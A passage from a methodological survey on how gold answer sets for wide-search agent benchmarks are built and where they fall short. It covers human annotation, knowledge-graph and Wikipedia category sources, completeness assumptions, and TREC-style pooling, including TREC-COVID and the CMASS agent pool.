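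Wong and colleagues built the 200 WideSearch questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in five stages:

1. Annotators selected real user queries and rewrote them as clear questions.
2. A human annotator searched the web exhaustively for each question, compiled the gold table, and logged the time, the queries and the number of pages consulted.
3. The team discarded any question that a language model could answer completely without searching.
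4. They discarded any question that had taken the annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten pages.
5. They collected a commercial agent's response to each remaining question and had both the grading program and human experts score it. If the two scores were less than 95% similar, they revised the question and its gold table.

Only the annotator's search in the second stage directly aims at a complete table. The next two stages remove the easy questions, leaving those on which an annotator is most likely to miss something. The fifth stage mainly tests the grading program. If the experts score the response against the gold table, they and the program will both mark an unlisted concert as wrong, and their scores will agree. Wong and colleagues don't say whether the experts looked beyond the table at this stage. In a later test on 200 responses, the experts did grade against the gold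 table, and the program agreed with them about 98% of the time. This is good evidence that the program can match names and dates, but it doesn't show whether rows are missing.

It is also unclear how many people worked on each table. Wong and colleagues write that each question in the second stage went to "a human annotator", but elsewhere they write that multiple annotators produced every table through several rounds of searching, revision and cross-validation. Both descriptions could be true if one person compiled a table and others then revised it. But revising someone else's table is a weaker check than searching independently, and the paper doesn't report how many rows the later rounds added.

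Wong and colleagues had pairs of people search independently to measure how hard the questions were, rather than to check that the gold answers were complete. Thirty participants worked on 100 of the questions, with two people answering each one. For this measurement, the researchers kept only the more accurate person's record. An average question took 2.33 hours and 44 web pages.

Comparing those 100 pairs of answers could have helped the researchers measure completeness. They could have counted the correct rows that only one person found, and checked whether either person had found a correct row that was missing from the gold table.

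### How often one person gets the whole table right

In a separate test, Wong and colleagues recruited ten more annotators and gave them two questions each, 20 in total. The annotators worked alone, with any tools they liked, including AI assistants, and took as long as they needed to feel confident that their answers were complete.

Four of the 20 answers (20%) matched the gold table exactly. The average F1 was 69.2% when scored by row and 82.4% when scored by cell. At the time, the best AI system matched 5.1% of the tables.

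People can fail a table without overlooking most of its members, because a table can contain thousands of cells and one wrong venue is enough to fail it. The annotators' cell-level F1 implies that they found at least 70% of the gold cells on average, since an F1 of $F$ requires a recall of at least $F/(2-F)$, whatever the precision. The remaining cells, at most 30%, include both missing rows and wrong details, and the published scores do not separate the two.

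Even so, the result casts doubt on gold sets that one person compiles. All ten annotators believed they had finished, yet most of their answers differed from the reference. If a benchmark's builders made its gold tables the same way and with the same success rate, only about a fifth of the tables would be flawless, and an agent that was always right would score about 20% on exact match. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 questions, and the true success rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%.

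The test also can't establish that the gold tables are correct. Suppose one person of similar ability had made each gold table, and mistakes were independent. An annotator would then match the table only when both were right. If each were right 45% of the time, they would match about 20% of the time ($0.45^2 \approx 0.2$). So a benchmark with errors in more than half of its tables could produce the same result as one with perfect tables. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to review the mismatches and decide who was right.

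Wong and colleagues are much more optimistic about groups. They state in their abstract that, given enough time, cross-validation by multiple people can achieve a success rate near 100%. They do not report an experiment that scored answers a group had produced together. Their closest support is their account of how the annotators built the gold tables, which makes the claim circular. If a group's agreed table becomes the reference, the group scores 100% however many rows it missed. In the abstract of the 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, they change the best AI system's score from 5% to 7% and keep the claim about people.

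The claim may still be roughly right for well-documented questions. A fair test would have one group produce a cross-checked table and a separate group build the reference from different sources. Failing that, the builders could publish how many rows each extra person added. If the third person added almost none, readers would have some reason to think a fourth would add few.

### Evidence from systematic reviews

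Medical research handbooks generally recommend that two people screen search results independently and then settle their differences. Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected four evaluations of this practice, covering 23 individual screenings by nine reviewers. Individual reviewers missed a median of 5% of the eligible studies, but the range was from 0% to 58%.

The six experienced reviewers missed a median of 3% of eligible studies, compared with 13% for the three with less experience. One of the less experienced reviewers missed 11 of the 19 studies in one review. Two reviewers working on the same records often missed very different numbers of studies. In one set of records with 29 eligible studies, one reviewer missed seven and the partner missed none.

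Across all 23 screenings, the reviewers missed 53 of 733 eligible studies, or about 7%. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* (2023) found comparable results with a different design, which used the combined results of three individual screeners as the reference.

For most of these screenings, the reference is what two people agreed on after screening the same records. It omits any study that both people missed, so the true share of missed studies could be higher. Screening is also easier than building a gold set, because the eligible studies are already among the records the database returned, while an annotator searching the open web also has to find the candidates.

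There is less evidence about repeating the search itself. Hamilton and colleagues had two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, independently rerun the database searches from the ten reviews. Both had the original search strings and date limits, but the number of records differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 of 43 searches for one specialist and 21 of 43 for the other. But a search that returns more records may just return more irrelevant ones, and two searches with equal counts may have found different studies.

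Hamilton and colleagues also describe an earlier replication in which Ford and colleagues rechecked eight reviews of drug treatments for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed a total of 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35 others. These reviews were published in a field with strict standards for completeness, so benchmark builders have little reason to expect a single annotator to do better.

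Missing a study in a medical review often matters less than missing an item in a gold set. When Hamilton and colleagues recalculated the reviews' main results before seeing the originals, only one of the ten changed direction or statistical significance. A pooled estimate barely changes if one small trial is missing, but under exact-set match, the whole reference is wrong if it omits a single concert.

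### Costs and shared blind spots

Each extra searcher adds many hours of work. At 2.33 hours per question, one person would need about 470 hours to answer all 200 WideSearch questions. Three independent searches would take about 1,400 hours, not counting the time to merge the lists and check the items that only one person found. Gupta and colleagues needed three reviewers for each of 900 questions. They also warn that answers can go out of date when source websites change, so the dataset needs periodic manual review.

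Jeong concludes that complete tables are too expensive to make by hand if a benchmark has to keep up with the web, and that they barely exist outside English. Ko-WideSearch therefore relies on an automated pipeline, and native speakers only spot-check the results.

Builders can save money by having the second person recheck only the candidates that the first one rejected. *Paper 2* (2022), which gives guidance on rapid medical reviews, recommends a similar check of all excluded studies if resources allow. Rechecking catches qualifying items that the first annotator wrongly dismissed, but not those that the annotator never found. That may be enough for a list from a single official table, but for concerts scattered across hundreds of local websites, the money is better spent on another full search.

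The more serious objection is that people who use the same search engine tend to miss the same answers. If the engine doesn't index a venue's old website, or ranks it on the tenth page of results, every annotator is likely to miss the same concert. Wu and colleagues made a similar point about people who all lack specialist knowledge.

Searchers in Saracevic and Kantor's DIALOG experiment used the same service and still found very different things, so sharing a tool does not force people to produce the same list. But they could search only what DIALOG contained, and the results omit anything that none of them retrieved. The experiment therefore can't measure shared blind spots.

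Shared blind spots limit how much extra searchers can help. Suppose each person finds 70% of the qualifying items. If their omissions are independent, three people together miss $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. Now suppose the search engine hides a tenth of the items from everyone, and each person still finds 70% overall by finding more of the rest. Three people together then miss about 11%, and even a hundred would miss 10%. Their lists would overlap more and more as the search went on, which could make the result look complete, and any estimate of the missing items based on that overlap would leave out the hidden tenth.

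Asking people to vary their keywords may not help much. Saracevic and Kantor found that the overlap in search terms explained only 2.5% of the variation in the overlap of retrieved items. Asking them to search different sources is more promising. Waffenschmidt and colleagues point out that medical reviewers also look in study registries, reference lists and reports from manufacturers and regulators, where they may find studies that the database search missed. For the Taylor Swift question, one annotator could search venue archives and another could search newspapers in each country's own language. Builders will probably gain more by giving two people different sources than by hiring a third to use the same search engine.

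## Taking the list from a knowledge graph, Wikipedia or an official register

Builders can skip most of this searching if someone already maintains the list. Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit, has more than 100 million items, and a program can cheaply turn them into questions and answers. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) chose 135 Wikidata relations, such as "received the award", and combined them with every entity that fitted. This produced 1,431,268 queries with at least five answers each, of which 60,792 passed automatic filters. Paid workers checked answers for only the 2,000 questions in the evaluation sets.

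A large volunteer source may also be more complete than a small team's list. Its contributors live in many countries, read different newspapers and can add to the same entry for years. They are less likely to all miss the same items than three annotators who use the same search engine.

Some official sources have a further advantage, because the body that publishes them also decides who qualifies. A candidate wins a seat when the election authority declares the result, and a doctor is licensed when the licensing body enters the name in its register. On the question of who holds a licence on a given date, the register can be wrong only through a clerical error. Razniewski and colleagues give similar examples of records that are safe to treat as complete, including university enrolment, which requires a formal sign-up, and membership of major sports leagues.

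### From conditions to an answer list

Wikidata stores facts as triples, such as ⟨Gilbert Amy, occupation, pianist⟩. A query leaves one part of the triple open, so "occupation: pianist" selects everyone with that statement. Zhong, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RoMQA*, combine several such conditions into one question. For example, they ask which pianists born in Paris play Western classical music, and the gold set is

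$$G = \{x : \langle x, \text{occupation}, \text{pianist}\rangle\} \cap \{x : \langle x, \text{born in}, \text{Paris}\rangle\} \cap \{x : \langle x, \text{genre}, \text{Western classical}\rangle\}$$

The first set includes Anne Queffélec, Lily Maisky, David Fray and André Watts. The birthplace condition removes Fray, who was born in Tarbes, and Watts, who was born in Nuremberg. Queffélec and Maisky also meet the genre condition, so they are in the gold set, along with anyone else who meets all three conditions. Reversing the birthplace condition changes the question to one about classical pianists not born in Paris, and its gold set includes Fray and Watts.

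Zhong and colleagues generated these combinations automatically, with up to four conditions per question. Crowdworkers wrote each one as a natural question, and two more people checked that the wording matched the query. The team discarded 11% of the questions at this stage. The checkers were judging the wording, so they had no reason to look for a Paris-born pianist missing from Wikidata. Questions have 108.6 answers on average (the median is 11), so searching by hand for missing ones would have taken a lot of work.

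Amouyal and colleagues checked each answer against Wikipedia. For every fact, they looked for a sentence that mentioned both entities and used a language model to check whether it supported the fact. A manual analysis found that this step removed 70% of the false matches and 7.5% of the correct ones. They kept a question if at least 80% of its Wikidata answers passed, and included only the passing answers in the gold set. Crowdworkers later confirmed 96.6% of the answers they checked.

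The filter makes the gold set more accurate but less complete. It can remove a footballer whom Wikidata correctly lists because no sentence states clearly enough that he played for the club. Up to a fifth of a question's Wikidata answers can drop out this way, and an agent that returns one of them loses precision.

### Categories and tables

Wikipedia's editors also sort articles into categories, such as novels set in Iceland. Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues (2023) built *QUEST*, a set of 3,357 questions about films, books, plants and animals, from these categories as they stood in June 2022. They collected the members of each category and its subcategories. They then combined these sets by intersection (novels published in 1991 and set in Iceland), union, or difference (trees of the northwestern United States that can't be found in Canada).

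Set operations can make gaps in the categories worse. Suppose each of two categories contains 90% of its true members, and the gaps are independent. Their intersection then contains 81% of the items that belong to both, and with three such categories the figure falls to 73%. If the same obscure items are missing from both categories, the intersection may still contain 90%.

Set differences can also put wrong items in the gold set. Suppose 100 tree species grow in the northwestern United States and 90 of them also grow in Canada. A question asking for the ones that don't grow in Canada then has ten correct answers. If both categories are 90% complete with independent gaps, the gold set will contain about nine of those ten species. It will also contain about eight wrong ones, which grow in Canada but are missing from the Canadian category, so nearly half the gold set will be wrong. Malaviya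 and colleagues limit how far the two categories in a difference question can overlap, which should reduce this error.

The faults come from the categories, not the set operations. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) tests search systems on 50,000 invented entities with explicit attribute lists, where the same operations give exact answers. It also tests them on QUEST and an extension of QUEST. The extension's 11,854 queries combine the same conditions in different ways, so one missing category entry can make several gold sets wrong.

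Tables are another source of ready-made lists. Amouyal and colleagues took 1,897 Wikipedia tables titled "List of ..." and used a classifier to find the column that names the members. They could then ask for every member, or only for those with a particular value in another column, such as a particular year in a list of nuclear whistleblowers. After filtering, they had 170 questions of the first type and 6,036 of the second.

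A table can omit items that fit its title. One QAMPARI question asks for satirical magazines, and its gold set comes from such a table. Satirical magazines aren't licensed, so there is no licensing register to check the table against, and small ones open and close often. The gold set for the question about museums in Concord, Massachusetts, is much safer to treat as complete because a person could check a single town.

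In *Total Recall QA* (2026), Rafiee, Soudani and colleagues ask for a number calculated from a set, such as a count or an earliest year. The agent must first find the set's members and their values. One question asks how many US states have a geographic centre south of New Jersey's and a lowest point in one of two places. Another asks for the earliest release year among a set of animated short films.

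A single number is easy to grade but doesn't show the set it was computed from. If the builders miss one film, a count will be wrong, but the earliest year will be wrong only if that film was the first. An agent can also give the right count from the wrong set if two errors cancel out. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did find omissions in some of the source sets.

### When a statement is missing

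Taking a gold set from a knowledge graph means treating every missing statement as false (the closed-world assumption), although the graph's own editors regard it as unfinished. If Wikidata has no statement that a pianist was born in Paris, the pianist may have been born elsewhere, or nobody may have entered the birthplace.

Razniewski and colleagues show the consequences with a small imaginary knowledge base about Marie Curie. It lists her Polish citizenship but not her Russian or French citizenship, and her Nobel Prize in Physics but not the one in Chemistry. Lists of French citizens and of chemistry laureates drawn from this knowledge base would both leave her out.

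Negative conditions are harder still. Under the open-world assumption, a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens has to return nobody, because any winner might have a US citizenship that the knowledge base doesn't record. To get a usable gold set, Zhong and colleagues subtract the people recorded as having the excluded property and keep everyone else. A Paris-born classical pianist with no recorded birthplace would be missing from the answer about pianists born in Paris and wrongly included in the one about pianists born elsewhere.

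The partial-completeness assumption is a compromise. If the graph lists at least one value for an entity's property, the builder assumes that it lists them all. If it lists none, the builder treats the values as unknown. This works well for birthplaces, since a person has only one. Fray's recorded birth in Tarbes rules out Paris, while a pianist with no recorded birthplace needs further research. The assumption works badly when a property can have several values. In the example above, it would imply that Curie was never a French citizen, because the graph lists only Poland.

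Explicit statements are more reliable where editors have added them. In Wikidata, editors can enter "no value" to record that a person had no children, which distinguishes this case from an empty field. Listing every false statement separately would be impractical, because there are practically infinitely many. Editors can also enter a total. If a graph gives the number of someone's children as four but names only three, one is missing, although the total doesn't show which. Razniewski and colleagues also describe programs that find such totals in text and compare them with the number in the graph.

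A third remedy is a completeness indicator, which marks where a graph is likely to be complete. An editor can record that all winners of a prize are now in Wikidata. Programs can also look for indirect signs:

- The set has almost stopped growing.
- An entity lacks a property that most similar entities have, such as a laureate with no recorded university.
- Independent samples of the set overlap heavily, which also allows statistical estimates of a class's size.

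Signs that a list is complete are useful for deciding where to look, but they can mislead. A list may stop growing because it is complete or because the volunteers lost interest. An editor's statement that a list is complete is better evidence if it cites a source or describes the search.

Even if a knowledge graph had every fact about the people it lists, the list would be incomplete because some people have no entry. A builder can use the partial-completeness assumption to decide whether Fray was born in Paris, but not to detect a pianist whom nobody has added to Wikidata. To detect missing people, the builder needs either a total from another source or a further search.

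QAMPARI, QUEST and RoMQA don't use these checks to select their questions. A builder starting today could at least avoid negative conditions on properties that can have several values, and prefer classes with a known total. This would leave fewer questions, but the source yields so many that the builder could discard most of them and still have enough.

### How large the gaps are

Amouyal and colleagues measured the gaps in QAMPARI. One of them took 200 random test questions and spent up to 12 minutes on each, looking for correct answers that the gold set lacked. The search added answers to 70% of the questions. Across all 200, it added an average of 3.13 answers per question and a maximum of 16.

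The evaluation questions have 13.23 gold answers on average. If the 200 sampled questions were typical and the additions were correct, gold coverage was at most about 81%, and a perfect agent would have had an F1 of about 0.89. Coverage was probably lower, because 12 minutes is a short search and the team couldn't read all of Wikipedia. A question such as who worked for the football club Burton has hundreds of gold answers and would have taken hours. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that their gold sets are incomplete, but they don't separate the answers that Wikidata lacked from those that their evidence filter removed.

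Malaviya and colleagues checked the apparent mistakes of their best search system and judged that 28.8% of the sampled "false positives" were relevant. In 97.7% of these cases, the item was missing from the category sets, so the annotators' later deletions explain very few of the omissions.

This doesn't mean that the gold sets lack 28.8% of their items, because the sample included only cases where the system and the gold set disagreed. But it has a large effect on precision. The system's measured precision was 16.5%, so 83.5% of its answers counted as wrong. If 28.8% of those were right, its true precision was about 40%:

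$$0.165 + 0.835 \times 0.288 \approx 0.405$$

If the system was also equally likely to find listed and unlisted items, gold coverage would be about 41%, the ratio of measured to true precision. That is hard to reconcile with the description of the category sets as having "relatively high recall". But the sample may overstate the problem, because it came from the validation questions and included highly ranked documents, which are more likely to be relevant than a typical wrong answer.

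Some of the disagreement is also about which items qualify. In a pilot study, three people rated 905 pairs of questions and films, and all three agreed on whether the film was relevant only 61.4% of the time. Malaviya and colleagues later had crowdworkers review the category members for films and books, and removed about 24% of the question-item pairs as irrelevant. They had no such review for plants and animals, which needed specialist knowledge. In a sample of gold items that their system had missed, they judged that almost 19% of the plants and animals didn't belong, compared with 9% of the films and books. Human review therefore seems to have removed many wrong items, but it couldn't add missing ones, since the reviewers saw only what the categories contained.

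### Which items a source tends to miss

Volunteer-edited sources have uneven coverage. The QUEST collection contains 146,368 films but only 50,784 books, although publishers have issued far more books than studios have made films. Malaviya and colleagues attribute the difference to Wikipedia's larger number of film entries. They also limited the size of some categories because very large ones are especially likely to be incomplete. An editor may add a film to the category for its country but forget the one for its decade, so the film can be listed as an answer to a question about the country and be missing from the answers to one about the decade.

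Razniewski and colleagues give several reasons why facts are missing from a knowledge base. The original source may be incomplete, or the fact may be in a printed document or on a web page that no other page links to. Volunteers have limited time, and automatic extraction is imperfect. According to their 2023 survey, the best programs found only 75% of the facts in one popular test. These causes make some omissions much more likely than others. For example, a pianist who performed before the web, in a country with few Wikidata editors, is more likely to be missing than a current star with an English Wikipedia page.

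Official registers have fewer gaps of this kind, but a builder can easily use one to answer the wrong question. A register of licensed doctors may still list doctors who have died or been suspended. It may also delete former members, so it can't be used to list everyone who has ever been licensed. Similarly, a list of election winners no longer matches the list of sitting members once someone resigns.

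The legal definition may also differ from the ordinary one. An aviation authority can say which companies may carry passengers, but "low-cost airline" is a commercial description. The register therefore gives the builders of a question like Jeong's a finite list of candidates, but they still have to decide which licence holders count as low-cost.

### Treating one document as the whole answer

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on its source documents. For each topic, it uses a document with broad coverage and treats that document's passages as everything there is to find. The documents are 120 Wikipedia articles, which average 46 passages each, and 80 surveys of machine-learning research, which average 103.

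The agent sees only the document's abstract and writes queries to uncover the rest. Each query returns every passage whose text is similar enough to it, according to a numerical measure with a fixed threshold. The score is the share of passages found:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{passages retrieved}}{\text{passages in the document}}$$

The best agents found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those in the surveys. Even when Kim and colleagues showed the agent the article's structure with the missing passages marked, the best result on Wikipedia was 57.6%.

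The main benefit is that the total number of correct items is known. The environment contains only the document's own passages, so an agent can't retrieve a correct item that the builders missed. Kim and colleagues can also ask an agent to estimate what share of the correct items it has found, then compare the estimate with the true share. They use held-out examples to turn these estimates into ranges that contain the true share at the target rate of 90%. On the open web, nobody could check such an estimate without first knowing the full answer.

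The drawback is that the agent reconstructs one document instead of researching a topic. If the survey omits an important study, the environment lacks it too. A minor dispute that the survey covers in ten passages counts ten times as much as a central result covered in one. The environment also never returns irrelevant material, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent can reject it.

Scores depend heavily on how easily an agent can guess what the document contains. The six models found 10% to 19% of the passages in biomedical articles, but 40% to 68% in articles about cars. An article about a car has predictable sections on its engine, design and sales, so an agent can ask about them without knowing much about the subject. A high score shows that an agent asked questions similar to the document's contents, but the document's writers may have left out parts of the topic.

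### Complete according to a source

A gold set can contain everything in its source and still miss many correct answers. Let $T$ be the set of all items that meet the question's conditions, and $T_X$ the set of items that meet them according to source $X$. A gold set copied correctly from $X$ equals $T_X$, but it equals $T$ only if $X$ is complete and correct. Razniewski and colleagues discuss related ideas under the name relative recall, which measures a knowledge base against another reference or a particular use instead of all true facts.

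When a question names its source, the gold set only has to be complete according to that source. One DeepSearchQA question asks the agent to use Discogs, a user-maintained database of recordings, to find Dizzy Gillespie's shellac records with John Coltrane and list the tracks that credit Gillespie as writer. The gold set has four tracks. Because the question names Discogs, a fifth track on a rare pressing missing from the database would not make the gold set incomplete. The builders only have to check that they read Discogs correctly.

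This works only if the agent can consult the source. Malaviya and colleagues remove the category labels from their documents so that systems can't copy the answers. A system must therefore judge from an article's text whether a film qualifies, while the gold set depends largely on which categories editors chose. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) partly identifies the source by including in its prompt that the questions come from Wikipedia category names, along with how to interpret "and" and "or". This helps models interpret the questions, but they still can't see whether an editor forgot to add a film to a category.

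Removing the name of a source from a question changes what the gold set must contain. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues moved DeepSearchQA questions to their own document collection, they let revisers delete the clause naming the source if the collection couldn't support it. Any recalculated answer then had to pass their full completeness checks. This is the right rule, because Discogs may list only four of the tracks that Gillespie and Coltrane recorded on shellac.

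Naming the source narrows the task. The agent still has to find the right database, apply the conditions and copy the results without errors, which is useful and can be difficult. But it no longer has to decide which sources to trust or notice what they omit. If the named source lists four tracks and the agent finds a fifth in a record company's archive, the grader is right to mark the fifth wrong, even though the agent did better research than the question required.

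## Pooling what many search systems find

A list copied from one source inherits that source's gaps. Pooling draws instead on many search systems, and judges check only the merged results.

Pooling helps because different search systems miss different documents. A keyword search misses documents that use a synonym, while a system that compares meanings can find them but may overlook an unusual name. The merged list includes whatever any system found, as it would with several annotators, but adding another system costs far less than adding another person.

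The judges' work depends on the size of the pool, not the size of the collection. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the TREC-8 collection of 1999, which has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics (TREC's word for search requests). Judging every document for every topic would have taken more than 26 million decisions. The organisers pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 sets of results, which capped the number of decisions at 355,000. The systems often returned the same documents, so the judges made only 86,830.

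### From complete judgments to pools

Modern retrieval testing began with the Cranfield experiments, which the librarian Cyril Cleverdon led in England from 1958 to 1966. In the first project, a system succeeded if it found the one document from which the question had been written. The second project introduced relevance judgments on a collection of 1,400 documents. According to *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment* (Soboroff, 2010), Cleverdon thought complete judgments were more important than having many questions.

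Voorhees and colleagues write that judges of the first collections assessed every document for every topic. According to Robertson's *On the history of evaluation in IR* (2008), however, the second Cranfield project's team chose which documents to judge by searching manually and following citations, among other methods. They aimed to find all or nearly all the relevant documents, and researchers argued at length over how far the team had succeeded.

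Judging every document soon became impractical. Soboroff puts the limit at ten or twenty thousand documents, although one collection from 1998 reached 43,000. In 1975, Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a much larger "ideal" collection for researchers to share. Judges would assess only the documents found by independent searches, which could use any available method.

A few small collections used pools in the 1980s. TREC, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started in 1992, made the method work on a large scale by having research groups run the searches for free. It gave the groups the documents and topics, and they sent back their systems' results in return for a comparison with the other groups' results.

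### How a pool works

In TREC, a run is one system's ranked results for every topic. The organisers decide which runs to pool, known as the judged runs, and how far down each ranking to go, known as the pool depth. If $J$ is the set of judged runs and $k$ the depth, the pool for a topic is

$$\text{pool} = \bigcup_{s \in J} \{\text{documents that run } s \text{ ranks in its top } k\}$$

Judges assess everything in the pool without knowing which system found it. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant.

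In this small example, the letters are documents and the organisers pool Systems 1, 2 and 3 to a depth of three.

| Rank | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 (not pooled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | h | j |
| 2 | b | f | a | a |
| 3 | c | a | f | h |
| 4 | d | g | i | k |
| 5 | e | c | b | b |

The three systems contribute nine entries, but only five different documents: a, b, c, f and h. Suppose the judges find all of them relevant except c. System 3 then has four relevant documents in its top five, and Systems 2 and 4 have three each. System 4 gets credit for a, b and h even though it didn't contribute to the pool, because the contributing systems also found them.

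Now suppose that d and j are also relevant. The pool contains only four of the six relevant documents, and System 4 should have tied with System 3. Increasing the depth to four would add d but would require three more judgments. It wouldn't add j, because none of the pooled systems returned it. Including System 4 at depth three would add j and require only one more judgment.

Pooling treats every unjudged document as irrelevant. Soboroff says this assumption is false, but in his experience a deep pool from good and varied runs is unbiased and reasonably complete. When judges later assessed the documents ranked 101 to 200 for two early TREC collections, they found on average one new relevant document per run, though this varied a lot between topics. Two decades after TREC-8, Voorhees and colleagues had assessors judge 3,842 more documents from newer systems and runs left out of the original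 pool, and only 158 were relevant.

Larger collections need larger pools, which weakens the claim that judging effort doesn't depend on collection size. Soboroff compares TREC-8 with a much larger collection of web pages from 2005, both pooled to depth 100. In the larger collection, systems were still finding relevant documents near depth 100, so more probably ranked below the cutoff. Voorhees and colleagues conclude that pooling can't produce reliable collections of unlimited size without an unlimited judging budget.

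TREC's organisers also wanted pooling to find only enough of the relevant documents to compare systems fairly, whereas a gold set is meant to include all of them.

### How time pressure shaped the TREC-COVID pools

TREC-COVID tested searches of coronavirus research between April and July 2020. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) describes its five rounds, during which the collection grew from 51,103 articles to 191,175 and the number of topics from 30 to 50. Judges needed biomedical training, and the organisers had only about two weeks per round. They expected about 100 judgments per topic per week and got slightly more.

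In the first round, 56 teams submitted 143 runs. Because time was limited, the organisers pooled only the top seven articles from one run per team. An article that all 56 runs ranked eighth would have been left out of the pool. Judgments after this round totalled 8,691, including some from an initial set of baseline searches. That is about 290 per topic, compared with about 1,740 in TREC-8.

Because the runs overlapped, the pool covered more of each run than its depth alone would have. In most first-round runs, more than 20 of the top 50 articles had been judged for the typical topic. In the runs with the most overlap, about 35 had been judged, and the remaining 15 or so counted as irrelevant because nobody had looked at them.

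A shallow pool also limits how many relevant articles the judges can find. With 56 runs and a depth of seven, they could find at most 392 per topic. By the end of the project, they had found 699 for the topic on the origin of the virus, although some of these articles were added to the collection after the first round.

The organisers kept the judges working between rounds and pooled more deeply at the end. They finished with 69,318 judgments, and for some topics the judges had assessed 1% of the collection. The share of judged articles that were at least partly relevant ranged from 7.9%, for a topic on hand sanitiser, to 77.3%, for one on the immune reaction called a cytokine storm. When three-quarters of a pool is relevant, there are probably many more relevant articles outside it. The sanitiser pool is more likely to contain most of the relevant articles on its topic.

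Working in rounds made the overlap between systems harder to interpret. *TREC-COVID* (2020), the project's design paper, explains that teams could train their systems on the judgments from earlier rounds. Roberts and colleagues found that the runs generally became more alike as the project went on, so a larger share of each run's top results already had judgments. The growing overlap did not by itself show that the pool was nearly complete, because it came partly from systems converging on the same articles.

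### Pooling lists of entities

Search agents return entities such as concerts or companies, which are harder to pool than documents. A program can remove duplicate documents by their identifiers, but a company can have several names. In one search for US lighting merchants, an agent returned Progressive Lighting, a company whose store is called Lights Online. If the builders fail to match the two names, the gold set lists the company twice, and an agent that returns it once loses recall. If they wrongly merge two companies with similar names, the gold set loses a qualifying item.

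Each candidate company also takes longer to check than a document does. TREC-8's judges marked a document relevant if any part of it was relevant, and Roberts and colleagues assumed that an assessor could judge 50 articles in an hour. A company belongs in a gold set only if it meets every condition in the question, and checking each condition may require a different source.

Finally, an agent's list often has no meaningful order, so builders can't cut it off at a given rank. They must check every item or find another way to choose. They could check only the items that several agents returned, but this would discard the unusual finds that make pooling worthwhile.

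TREC had a similar problem in 2002 with systems that made a yes-or-no decision about each news story as it arrived. Soboroff describes how the organisers collected judgments in advance by having human assessors work over a week with seven search and classification systems, which used each batch of judgments to look for more relevant stories. The organisers later judged a sample of the participants' final results and found relatively few new relevant stories, mostly on topics that already had many. Builders of entity lists could do the same by pooling repeatedly before publication and then judging a sample of what new agents return.

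### The dynamic union in Table-as-Search

Lan, Henry and colleagues at Alibaba pool entities in this way in *Table-as-Search* (2026). They built a search agent that records candidates and missing details in a table, and wrote 20 questions based on real commercial searches to test it. One asks for 30 merchants, with contact details, that sell Adidas sneakers in Spain at competitive prices and have experience selling directly to consumers.

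The builders of one merchant-search benchmark considered it infeasible to list every merchant that qualifies. Their gold set is instead a "dynamic union" of verified matches from commercial systems such as Exa and Gemini Deep Research, two agents that they ran themselves, and human experts. Experts check the matches and keep a list of known wrong answers, so that nobody has to reject the same merchant twice. The union can grow as new systems find more valid answers.

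A system that contributes to the union has an advantage over one that doesn't, because all of its valid answers are in the gold set and none can be marked wrong. The limit of 30 answers increases this advantage, since two agents can both answer perfectly and return different merchants. Suppose 200 merchants qualify and the union lists 80 of them. If a new agent returned 30 valid merchants chosen at random from the 200, about 12 would be in the gold set. Its precision would be 40% until an expert checked the other 18.

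Comparisons between contributors are more reliable. If the experts have checked everything that each contributor returned, they know exactly how many correct merchants each one found, so precision is exact. Measured recall is too high if merchants are missing from the union, but by the same factor for every contributor to that question.

F1 can still rank the contributors wrongly, because an incomplete gold set favours agents that return fewer answers. Suppose a question sets no limit on the number of answers, and one agent returns 30 merchants, all valid, while another returns 50, of which 36 are valid. Measured against a union of 40 merchants, the first agent has an F1 of 0.86 and the second 0.80. If 100 merchants really qualify, their F1 scores are 0.46 and 0.48, so the second agent is slightly better.

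Lan and colleagues report that their new agent finds the right merchants with an F1 of 55.9%, compared with 51.2% for Gemini Deep Research and 39.3% for a multi-agent baseline that other researchers designed. All three contributed to the union, so contributing can't by itself explain the new agent's lead. But a lead of under five points over Gemini on 20 questions could easily be luck. The scores also don't measure how the new agent would compare with a system whose answers the experts have never checked.

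Reporting how many matches each contributor found would help readers judge such a gold set. If one agent supplied half of the merchants that only one contributor found, the pooled set would depend heavily on how that agent searches.

### What three agents added to CMASS

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues publish such a count for CMASS, although they pool documents rather than answers. They ran three agents on all 423 questions, using GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B, and recorded every document the agents opened or their searches returned. These documents could supply further evidence for or against each question's candidates.

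The logs contained 49,885 question-document pairs, of which 41,312 had not been judged before. The logs didn't record ranks, so the builders couldn't cut the pool at a fixed depth. Instead, they wrote phrase patterns for each fact that a question depends on and had Claude models judge only the 4,403 pairs whose text matched a pattern. They kept 3,102 of these pairs and added 354 duplicates of the documents in them, for a total of 3,456 new relevance judgments.

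| Agents that retrieved the document | Judgments added |
|---|---|
| Sol only | 598 |
| Gemma only | 1,005 |
| Qwen only | 1,353 |
| Two of the three | 440 |
| All three | 60 |

In 2,956 cases, or 86% of the total, only one agent had found the document. This supports pooling, since leaving out any of the three agents would have lost hundreds of documents. But the count excludes the 8,573 pairs that had already been judged. These probably include the obvious documents that all three agents tend to find, so the real overlap between the agents is higher than the table suggests.

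Agents can also find different documents but the same answers, because several documents can support the same fact. On DeepSearchQA questions, Sol retrieved an average of 15% of the relevant documents, but these supported 76% of the facts needed. Pooling the agents' answers instead would probably have shown more overlap than pooling their documents did.

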